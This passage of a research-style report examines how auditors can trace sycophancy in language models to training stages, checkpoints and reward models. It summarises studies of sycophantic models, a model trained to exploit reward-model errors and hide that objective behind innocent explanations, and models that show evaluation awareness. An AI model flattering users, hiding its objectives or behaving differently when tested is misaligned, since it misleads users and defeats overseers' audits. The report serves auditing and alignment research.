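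A reward based on thumbs-up clicks would probably leave much less obvious evidence. The training data would contain ordinary conversations with clicks attached, and no document would explain what the reward model had learned from them. Another LessWrong reader similarly worried that much of the approach might fail if a hidden behavior came from reinforcement learning instead.

Access also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI investigator chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools and had it play the same game. It succeeded in only 13 percent of attempts, partly because it often fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

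In AuditBench, the AI investigator identified the hidden behavior 35.5 percent of the time with chat alone and 58 percent with its best black-box tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text. Tools that used internal states did worse than that black-box tool. The test didn't cover tracing a behavior to its training, since the investigator only had to name the behavior and never had the training data. The black-box tool's advantage also came mostly from the models trained on documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Outsiders may not have the best tool, since a normal chat window doesn't let them bypass the conversation format.

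### Trading access for queries and computing power

An auditor needs data and compute as well as access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and changed how much of the audited model it had access to, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had. "Data" here means queries to the finished model and its answers, not the data the developer trained it on. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added numerical scores or word probabilities, then the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of its computation.

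| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer reports a classifier's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | 4 open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

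In the first task, a test of fairness, access made little difference. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The share of answers that flatter the user is also an average of outputs, so someone who wants to measure it should probably ask for more queries before the weights.

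Access mattered much more for detecting manipulated responses. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Outsiders testing a chatbot also have to trust that the advertised model is the one answering. But they may do better than guessing, because a paragraph of text contains much more information than a yes or no.

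For detecting lies, nearly all the benefit of looking inside the model came from the hidden layer closest to the output. That layer added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra transcripts could provide most of that benefit without access to hidden layers. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes with one layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. How well extra transcripts substituted for hidden layers varied by model, and for Mistral's model they could make up for the missing layers entirely.

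Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on replies from models whose system prompts instructed them either to be truthful or to deceive. With full access and the most data, the probes' scores averaged 0.99 on this kind of lie but only 0.67 on kinds they hadn't seen, and extra training transcripts often lowered their scores on the unseen kinds. Similarly, if researchers build a sycophancy detector by instructing models to flatter, it might miss flattery that a model learned from user approval.

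None of the three tasks required the auditor to find a cause. In the lie-detection task, the system prompt caused the training lies, and Goyal and colleagues hid that prompt from the probe. The probe only had to detect lies, so even a perfect score would not have shown that it could distinguish instructed lies from those the model had learned in training. They also didn't vary access to weights, training data, internal documentation or deployment logs, though they suggest all of these as extensions. Their finding that access has diminishing returns therefore applies only to hidden layers, and a regulator can't use it to judge how useful a checkpoint or a reward model would be.

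Researchers could use the same method to study attribution, but they would need many assistants whose training they already knew. Some might have learned to flatter from a user-approval reward and others from SFT examples, with both groups flattering equally often. Auditors with different levels of access would then try to tell the two groups apart. The fairness experiment used 1,155 classifiers just to train its probes. Post-training Olmo 3 cost roughly $440,000, so producing that many assistants at the same price would cost about $500 million. AuditBench is a cheaper place to start, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released its models, which they made by adding small trained components to an existing model. Some of these models have the same hidden behavior but different training, so researchers could ask auditors to identify the training method as well as the behavior.

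## What can intermediate checkpoints show?

Checkpoints let researchers follow a behavior as it develops during training. They run the same test on the base model, the SFT checkpoint, the preference-optimized checkpoint and the released model, and see where the score changes. If flattery jumps between the SFT checkpoint and the next one, preference optimization is the likely cause. This takes far less compute than a retraining comparison because nobody has to train a new model. But the developer has to release the checkpoints, and even most open models come without them.

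Three studies from 2026 used this method to look for the origin of sycophancy. They seem to disagree, mostly because they measured different things.

### Three open models at four points in training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* ran three tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The first measures how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user argues against its answers to math and medical questions. In the second, a user describes their background and opinions and asks the model to take a side. A model that ignored this information would side with the user about half the time. The third scores replies to requests for advice, for instance on whether the replies validate the user's feelings or avoid direct guidance.

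| Test (scores in percent) | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-optimized | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
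| Flatters in giving advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92 percent of the preference-optimized checkpoint's. Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. The researchers concluded that preference optimization is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that developers should look earlier in training.

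The scores show that a model can be very sycophantic before preference optimization begins. But the 92 percent figure makes the early stages look more important than they are, because a model that answered the opinion test at random would score 50, which is already 54 percent of Tülu 3's score after preference optimization. It makes more sense to measure each stage's share of the increase. Tülu 3's score rose 19.9 points, from 72.1 to 92.0, over SFT and preference optimization. SFT contributed 12.7 of those points, or 64 percent, and preference optimization contributed the other 36 percent.

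Three of the four increases belong to OLMo 3, whose score rose during preference optimization on every test. Since the nine comparisons involve only three training recipes, it might be better to say that preference optimization consistently raised sycophancy somewhat in one recipe and mostly didn't in the other two.

OLMo 3's opinion scores are the most surprising in the table. The model started at 71.6, and SFT added 8.0 points and preference optimization 2.2. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, added 11.7, more than the other two stages combined. Most of that increase came from political questions, where agreement rose from 75.2 to 93.0 percent, and from questions about language-processing research, where it rose from 79.8 to 92.5 percent.

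This stage is supposed to reward answers that a program can check, and no program can check whether a user is right about politics. The rewards may have taught the model to follow cues in the prompt more closely, including the user's opinion, or some of them may have favored agreement more directly. The checkpoints aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but they show which stage to investigate. A researcher who had tested nothing after the preference-optimized checkpoint would have missed more than half of the total rise.

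The missing-checkpoint problem also affects SmolLM3. On the first test, the base model scored 65.9. The score fell to 24.5 after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, and rose to 53.4 after SFT. If the mid-training score is right, mid-training greatly reduced the behavior and SFT then more than doubled it. Had SmolLM3's developers not released the mid-training checkpoint, SFT would appear to have made the model more steadfast. The developers made the final model by averaging the weights of two checkpoints, so the last fall in the score, from 48.0 to 42.6, came from this merge and not from further training.

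Base models are also hard to test because they haven't learned to hold a conversation. In the advice test, a judge model rated only 15 to 48 percent of their responses as usable, meaning coherent and addressed to the user's situation. OLMo 3's base model validated the user in 26 percent of all its responses to general advice questions, but in 47 percent of the usable ones. SFT therefore increased validation by 58 percentage points if all the base model's responses count, or by 37 if only the usable ones do. For base models in this test, the table includes only usable responses.

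### Using a checkpoint to score the training data

*Don't Blame The Preferences* also tried to identify the data responsible. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it gave sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They ran samples of the training data through the released model and measured how strongly each sample activated that direction.

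On average, SFT and preference data scored about the same for sycophancy in SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all from SFT. The researchers inferred that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

This is much weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 consists of math problems about invented people. In a typical example, the answer calculates what a Mr. Johnson will spend on taking his three children to a swimming pool, with no obvious flattery. The researchers noticed that high-scoring examples tend to name people and use cheerful words, so the direction may partly measure those features. The direction also failed an important check in OLMo 3. Strengthening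 it while the model wrote should have made the model more sycophantic, but the sycophancy score rose by only 0.8 points out of 100, with a standard error of 3.4.

Counting examples is also a poor measure of influence, because one preference pair can change a model more or less than one SFT example. And the method couldn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage with the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions. OLMo 3's developers released the prompts and rewards from that stage but not the answers the model wrote during it, so there was nothing to score.

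### Why a change in answers can mislead

Yao and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints from five model families. They used multiple-choice questions to read the probability a model gave to each option, and inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. This let them separate two quantities that an ordinary sycophancy score combines.

The first is the model's *lead*, which measures how strongly it preferred its own answer before the user made a suggestion:

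lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The second is the *push*, the amount by which the suggestion reduced that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose one model has a lead of 0.5, which means it gives its own answer about 1.6 times the probability of the user's suggested answer. A push of 1.0 changes the lead to −0.5, so the model switches to the user's answer. A second model has a lead of 2.0, which makes its own answer about 7.4 times as probable. A push of 1.5 reduces the lead to 0.5, so the model keeps its answer. The user influenced the second model more, but a test that counts changed answers would rate the first model as sycophantic and the second as robust.

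(With more than two options, a large push doesn't guarantee a switch to the suggested answer, because a third option may come out ahead. Yao and colleagues found that this was rare.)

The distinction matters for comparing checkpoints because, across the families, later training made the top answer's lead over the second-best option between two and twenty times larger. The released models therefore changed fewer answers than their base models under the same suggestion, even though it pushed them about as hard or harder. Someone who looked only at changed answers might wrongly conclude that post-training had removed the model's deference.

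To avoid this problem, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions by the size of the lead and compared models on questions where their leads were similar. They found that deference to a stated view starts in pretraining. A professor's view already moved base models more than the view of a stranger who is usually wrong. They made ten such comparisons on four datasets for each pair of base and released models, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200 cases.

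Some of this deference is a response to an answer being mentioned, rather than to the user. A sentence that only listed B as one of the options also made B more likely, and had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that B was correct. In the base models, the professor's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of the mention. After post-training, it added two to four units in three of the model families, but the amount hardly changed in the models built on Llama 3.1.

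Capitulation developed differently. In this test, the model answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. Each released model gave up more than half of its correct answers on the questions where it had been least certain. This rate fell as certainty rose, but how quickly it fell differed between recipes. On the questions where the models had been most certain, it ranged from 6 to 52 percent.

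Capitulation had appeared by the SFT stage in both families for which Yao and colleagues had an SFT checkpoint. The effect of preference optimization then depended on the recipe, with capitulation falling in Tülu 3 and rising in OLMo 2. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also found that Tülu 3 dropped fewer correct answers after preference optimization, so two quite different tests found an improvement in that model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that DPO raised capitulation in OLMo 3 from 12 to 32 percent.

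In the table above, all three base models drop correct answers more often than their SFT versions do, which still conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers. Both studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from which Tülu 3 was made, so the difference must come from the tests.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* always told the model which wrong answer to prefer, and often added a false claim of expertise, an invented argument or a made-up citation. Half of the time, this material came before the question, so the model had not yet given an answer. That half measures deference as Yao and colleagues define it. The Llama base model dropped 59 percent of its correct answers under this treatment. When Yao and colleagues named an alternative in the user's reply, it switched on about half of the questions. When they only expressed doubt, it abandoned its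 answer on at most about a fifth, even where that answer's lead was small. How often the same model changes its answer can therefore depend on what the user says.

The study has limits. It reads a single letter as each model's answer, and a model that reasons before answering might behave differently. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the claim about capitulation is based on results from three base models.

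### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai (2026) tracked sycophancy in much finer detail in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lines of open models.

Each test begins with a short moral story. In one, the narrator puts peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed, expressed doubt or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Huang and Cai tested every story with each first verdict and measured how much more often the model reversed that verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

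At the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46 percent of the time even when the user made a neutral remark instead of objecting. Without this control, that behavior would have looked like sycophancy.

Most of the models already yielded to users before post-training, but the behavior appeared at different points. In OLMo 3 7B, a user's disagreement raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the main pretraining stage. This effect reached 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, which included instruction data. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon yielded from the first checkpoint Huang and Cai could test.

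The OLMo 3 result shows why checkpoints within a stage are useful. A researcher with only the released base model would have attributed the behavior to pretraining. With the extra checkpoints, Huang and Cai could see that much of the rise happened when the data changed. They still can't say which part of the new data was responsible, because the developers changed several things at once.

Later training moved the average up or down, usually by a modest amount. Across 29 lines of models, the median change between base and released model was 11 percentage points. OLMo 3's ordinary assistant yielded less than its base model, and the version trained for reasoning yielded more.

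The average hides large differences between questions, however. Meta and another developer each made an assistant from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model. On the peanut story, disagreement raised the chance of a reversed verdict from 12 to 94 percent for the other developer's assistant, Hermes 3, and from 49 to 60 percent for Meta's.

Huang and Cai therefore recorded how strongly each model yielded on each of 240 stories, and asked which earlier checkpoint best predicted the released model's pattern. They first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers without any pressure from the user. Then they added its responses to pressure and calculated how much of the remaining error this removed:

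share removed = 1 − (squared error with pressure responses ÷ squared error without them)

Researchers tried four sources of information for predicting how Tülu 3 8B would respond to a stated opinion. Suppose the first prediction has a squared error of 100 in each case.

| Source of the pressure responses | Share of error removed | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| Its base model | 3 percent | 97 |
| Its own SFT checkpoint | 44 percent | 56 |
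| Its own preference-optimized checkpoint | 85 percent | 15 |
| Meta's assistant, made from the same base | 19 percent | 81 |

The base model is almost no help in predicting which stories will make the finished assistant yield. That pattern forms during post-training, partly in SFT and largely in preference optimization. Preference optimization can therefore substantially change which users the model yields to, and on which questions, even if it leaves the average rate of yielding unchanged or lowers it, as it did for Tülu 3 on two of the three tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

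The high figure for the preference-optimized checkpoint is partly expected, since it is the last major checkpoint before the released model and the two have very similar weights. The low figure for Meta's assistant matters more for access, because outsiders who can't get a company's checkpoints may study an open model with a similar history instead. Meta's assistant came from the same base model and still removed only 19 percent of the error. When the user expressed doubt without naming an alternative, it removed 1 percent.

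For five released models, Huang and Cai added readings of the substitute model's internal states to the prediction. These readings reduced the error further, in one case by 26 percentage points. The assistant's own earlier checkpoints remained the best basis for prediction, so full access to a substitute does not replace access to them.

Huang and Cai also tested what this would mean for an audit, using the 48 stories on which the larger Tülu 3 70B yielded most to pressure. An auditor using the model's preference-optimized checkpoint would have found about 43 of them, compared with 24 using a related assistant and about 10 choosing at random. An auditor who chose the stories on which the released model wavered most *without* pressure would have found none.

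An auditor who has the released model can test it on all 240 stories. The earlier checkpoint is more useful for working out when the model acquired its weaknesses, or for choosing what to test before a release. The preference-optimized checkpoint isn't always the one that matters. OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its pattern during the final reinforcement learning stage. When OLMo 3's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the base model predicted between 33 and 94 percent of the result. Outside researchers need checkpoints from every stage because nobody can know in advance which one will be informative.

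### Evidence that later training removes

Researchers can also find evidence in earlier checkpoints that they can no longer get from the released model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Anthropic's auditing game using the open Llama 3.3 70B. As in the original, they first trained the model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit those errors, for instance by recommending movies when nobody had asked for any, and finally trained it to hide that it was doing so. They used DPO for the last two steps.

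An automated red-teaming system used Claude to devise ways of getting the truth out of the model, and made 100 attempts at each stage. The model readily confessed after the first and second steps. In one conversation, it explained that its odd way of writing probabilities came from a bias in the reward models used in its training. After the third step, confessions fell to almost zero, even when the red-teaming system was given the secret in advance. The model then answered the same question by saying that it simply found the format helpful.

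The model continued to exploit the errors just as often. An outsider with only the released model would see the odd habits but get an innocent explanation for them, while one with the second checkpoint could get the real explanation by asking it. Two other techniques failed in the same way after the third step, although one of them had exposed Anthropic's original model in 11.4 percent of samples.

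A model's confession gives investigators a lead, but it doesn't prove the cause. This model also cited a University of Oxford study of these biases that appears in the invented documents it was trained on. It was repeating its training data and had no independent knowledge of how its developers trained it. The confession would still have led investigators to the cause, because in this case the cause was in those documents. If the cause had been a thumbs-up reward, the training data might not have contained any description of it for the model to repeat.

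Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their model to hide its objective. An ordinary assistant might never go through such a stage, but a developer could produce a milder version of it by accident. Training an assistant not to talk about its own training may make it less informative without making it any less sycophantic.

Training can also change how a model behaves in tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI on a study published in September 2025. Over one reinforcement-learning run in that study, evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. So if a later checkpoint flatters less, training may have made it more honest, or better at noticing that someone is measuring flattery. Researchers would need to check whether the improvement also appears in prompts that look like ordinary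 use.

### The stage that comes first gets the credit

A change between two checkpoints shows when a behavior appeared. To attribute the behavior to the training stage between them, researchers also need to know what would have happened without that stage, which the change doesn't necessarily show.

Suppose a base model scores 70 on a sycophancy test, SFT raises the score to 88, and preference optimization raises it to 90. SFT seems to be responsible for 18 of the 20 points, but the preference data might bring almost any model to 90 because its labels favor roughly that much flattery. In that case, cleaning up the SFT data might have lowered the score after SFT to 72 without changing the final score.

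*Don't Blame The Preferences* reports opinion scores between 91.7 and 93.5 for all three released models, but the scores rose at different stages of training. SmolLM3 was already above 90 after mid-training, Tülu 3 reached 92 with preference optimization, and OLMo 3 caught up only in its last stage. SmolLM3's later stages might also have raised its score if it had not already been so high. It is equally possible that they had no effect. To find out, someone would have to run those stages on a version of SmolLM3 that started with a low score.

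### Flattery inherited from older chatbots

It is also unclear whether "pretraining" means the same thing in a recent model as it did a few years ago. ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and web text collected since about the end of 2023 contains large amounts of its output, along with many conversations between users and assistants. A base model trained on that text may continue a prompt that looks like a chat in the style of those assistants, including their sycophancy.

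Suppose human feedback made an early version of ChatGPT sycophantic, its conversations spread across the web, and another company trained a base model on them. Researchers testing that company's checkpoints would find sycophancy in the base model and attribute it to pretraining. They would be right that the behavior came from the new model's pretraining text, but the original cause would be ChatGPT's training on user or rater approval. Preference optimization might then add little sycophancy to the new model, because the model would already flatter users about as much as the reward encourages.

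Preference training can also influence a model more directly, through its SFT data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT data for the models it tested. This weakens its title claim considerably. The study shows that these three models didn't need their own preference optimization to become sycophantic, but it can't rule out that other models' preference optimization was responsible.

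Some evidence suggests that inheritance isn't the whole explanation. As Yao and colleagues recount, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion. Wei and colleagues later found the same in the base versions of PaLM, a Google model from before ChatGPT's launch. Those models can't have learned it from ChatGPT transcripts. However, a rerun of one of these tests on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy, so even the older evidence is mixed. That evidence also concerns deference, which leaves open whether a base model that had never read a chatbot transcript would validate users' feelings, or could learn to capitulate from SFT examples that no chatbot had written.

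A researcher could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on a full pretraining corpus and one on the same corpus with chatbot conversations filtered out, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. Both models would then need the same post-training, with SFT examples written by people. Checkpoints from existing models can't replace that experiment, because the pretraining data of every recent base model probably includes some chatbot text.

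### What open models leave out

The open models also lack the reward based on user feedback that OpenAI suspected in April 2025. For post-training, *Don't Blame The Preferences* lists only example answers, preference pairs and verifiable rewards. The finding that preference optimization added little sycophancy in these models therefore can't be applied to a reward based on users' approval. Users tapping a thumbs-up may favor quite different things from annotators comparing two answers, and a developer can give users' approval as much weight as it likes.

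Only a developer with such a product could supply the relevant checkpoints. Besides the March and April versions of GPT-4o, outside researchers would want as many checkpoints as possible from the training in between, to see how quickly the flattery grew. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward partway through the run, a sudden rise in flattery soon afterward would be good evidence that this reward caused it. But if the thumbs reward and the other rewards were all active from the first step, every checkpoint would reflect all of them, and saving more checkpoints would not separate their effects.

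## What can queries to the reward model show?

By querying the reward models, outside researchers might be able to separate rewards whose effects are mixed together in every checkpoint. The scores show what each reward encouraged. To work out what the assistant learned, researchers also need to know how the developer combined the rewards and how the assistant responded to them.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

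A standard reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers fit it to comparisons in which a labeler saw two answers to the same prompt and chose one. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores imply that labelers would split evenly. A gap of 1 implies that 73 percent would choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 implies 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as likely as possible. If two thirds of labelers choose a flattering answer over a blunt one, the best-fitting gap is log 2, or about 0.69.

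The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. If flattering a poet scores 3 and flattering a programmer scores 1, that doesn't mean the reward favors flattering poets, so a tester has to compare answers to the same prompt.

### Designing a paired test

In the basic test, researchers take many prompts and, for each one, have the reward model score two answers that differ only in flattery or agreement. OpenAI's audit of its Nerdy reward was a looser version of this test.

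Agreement and praise need separate tests. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats echoing a user's false claim and praising the user as different behaviors. In an invented example, a reward model scores a plain correction at 1.2, adds 0.3 for praise and subtracts 0.3 for agreeing with the false claim. A tester who compared the plain correction with an answer that both praised and agreed would find a tie, and would miss that the reward pushes the assistant to praise its users.

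Other features of the answers can distort the result. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models and found that all of them penalized uncertainty. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Some also favored long answers, while others penalized them. People often hedge and use more words when they correct someone, so a tester who doesn't control for hedging and length may mistake either bias for a preference for agreement.

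Fein and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of sycophancy by changing the prompt instead of the answers. They took multiple-choice questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added the user's suggestion to the question.

| Reward model | Scores the user's wrong answer highest | Scores the correct answer highest when the user suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24 percent | 96 percent |
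| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31 percent | 89 percent |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43 percent | 84 percent |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58 percent | 99.6 percent |
| DeBERTa | 63 percent | 60 percent |

The AllenAI model shows a clear bias toward agreement. It nearly always gave the top score to the user's suggested answer when that answer was right, and it usually did so when the answer was wrong. The result for DeBERTa, an older model, is harder to interpret. It had answered all of these questions correctly, yet got only 60 percent right after the user suggested the correct answer. Adding any sentence to the prompt seems to disturb its scores, so the 63 percent probably isn't all due to agreement. Testing with a neutral remark, as Huang and Cai did with their checkpoints, would help separate the two effects.

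Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement. They couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. This also makes attribution harder, because an investigator can't easily remove only the bias toward agreement from the reward and retrain an assistant with it.

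### Anthropic's test of the reward model behind Claude 2

In an early test of this kind, described in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the preference model (their term for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train its commercial assistant Claude 2. The preference model had learned helpfulness from human judgments and harmlessness from AI judgments.

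Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, divided them into eight levels of difficulty, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored a flattering answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the flattering answer, but at the hardest level the flattering answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. If the levels were of equal size, the hardest had about 33 misconceptions, and the margin of error on the 45 percent is about 17 points either way.

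These answers differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 flattering answers and used a related preference model to pick the best one, while the bare corrections gave no explanation. The 95 percent figure therefore shows that the preference model could score a polished falsehood above a curt correction, but it doesn't measure how much the model rewarded agreement itself.

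Crowd-workers also became less reliable at choosing the explained correction as the misconceptions got harder. So part of the problem may have been in the human judgments, and a preference model that reproduced those judgments more accurately wouldn't have fixed that part.

Sharma and colleagues then examined how optimizing answers against the preference model affected "mimicry", in which an assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Mimicry fell when they sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the highest-scoring one, but it rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. An outsider with only the preference model's scores could not have predicted both results. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which the researchers took as a sign that pretraining and fine-tuning probably contributed.

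### When a biased reward makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when optimization increases agreement with false claims. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. A number β sets the size of the penalty. If training finds the best possible solution, the new model's probability of giving answer y is:

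π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. High-reward answers become more likely, and a smaller β makes the change larger.

Weak optimization amplifies agreement with a false claim if the answers that agree with it have a higher average reward than the answers that correct it, with each answer weighted by how often the reference model would give it.

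The stronger the optimization, the more its result depends on the highest scores. In an invented example, every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the rest score 5, so the average correction scores 0.5. If the reference model agrees half the time, weak optimization (β = 10) raises agreement to 51 percent. Stronger optimization (β = 1) makes the few high-scoring corrections much more likely, and agreement falls to 15 percent. Researchers who received only average scores could not predict this drop.

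A reward model's effect also depends on the reference model's existing behavior, so the same reward model can make one assistant much more sycophantic and barely affect another. If a reward doubles the odds of agreeing, a model that agreed half the time will agree 67 percent of the time, but one that agreed 1 percent of the time will agree only 2 percent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the labelers. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labelers' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections when the labelers' average log-odds of preferring them are positive. Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee this. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the rest, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous, win 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall,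 but the rare heavy losses lower the average log-odds to about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

To see how often rewards favor agreement in practice, researchers took questions on which the user holds a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

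They then sampled answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the scores favored agreement, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence that paired scores can predict which way a reward will push a model, at least when the same reward model picks the answers.

The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain. The researchers used one system prompt to produce agreement and another to produce corrections, so the two groups may also differ in tone. They acknowledge that the reward models may have partly favored an encouraging style.

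### Why the weights matter

When an assistant's rewards conflict, the scores alone don't show which one has more influence on its behavior. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April 2025 update that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" that training produces.

Suppose an outsider gets these scores, which are invented:

| Reward | Correct answer | Flattering answer |
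|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Let w be the weight on the thumbs reward and 1 − w the weight on the primary reward. The correct answer's total is (1 − w) × 1.0 + w × 0.2, or 1 − 0.8w. The flattering answer's total is (1 − w) × 0.4 + w × 1.0, or 0.4 + 0.6w. The flattering answer scores higher when w is greater than 3/7, about 0.43. At a weight of 0.3, the correct answer leads by 0.18, and at 0.5 the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Depending on w, the same test results are compatible with an assistant that learns to correct its users or one that learns to flatter them.

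The weights are hard to interpret without the scales of the rewards. If the developer doubled every thumbs score before adding it in, the flattering answer would get the higher total reward whenever the thumbs weight was above about 0.27.

The training method can also change how much a gap in reward matters. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The developer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of four answers score 0.50 and a flattering one scores 0.51, the flattering answer is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, the same as if it had scored 1.0. A gap that looks negligible in a paired test can therefore produce as large an update as a wide gap would when the other answers tie.

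### Program checks and AI judges

Some rewards come from sources such as programs that check mathematics, rather than from a model that scores one answer at a time. A paired test of such a program would show no preference for flattery, yet OLMo 3's agreement with its users' political opinions rose most in the training stage that relied on these programs.

Developers also use language models as judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes such a judge, chosen because the developers found that these judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry models. In a related NVIDIA project, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores and ranks them. The developers compare every pair of answers that the model being trained writes to a prompt, adjust the results for length, and add a bonus for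 good, concise answers. An outsider with access to only the judge would not see the length adjustment or the bonus.

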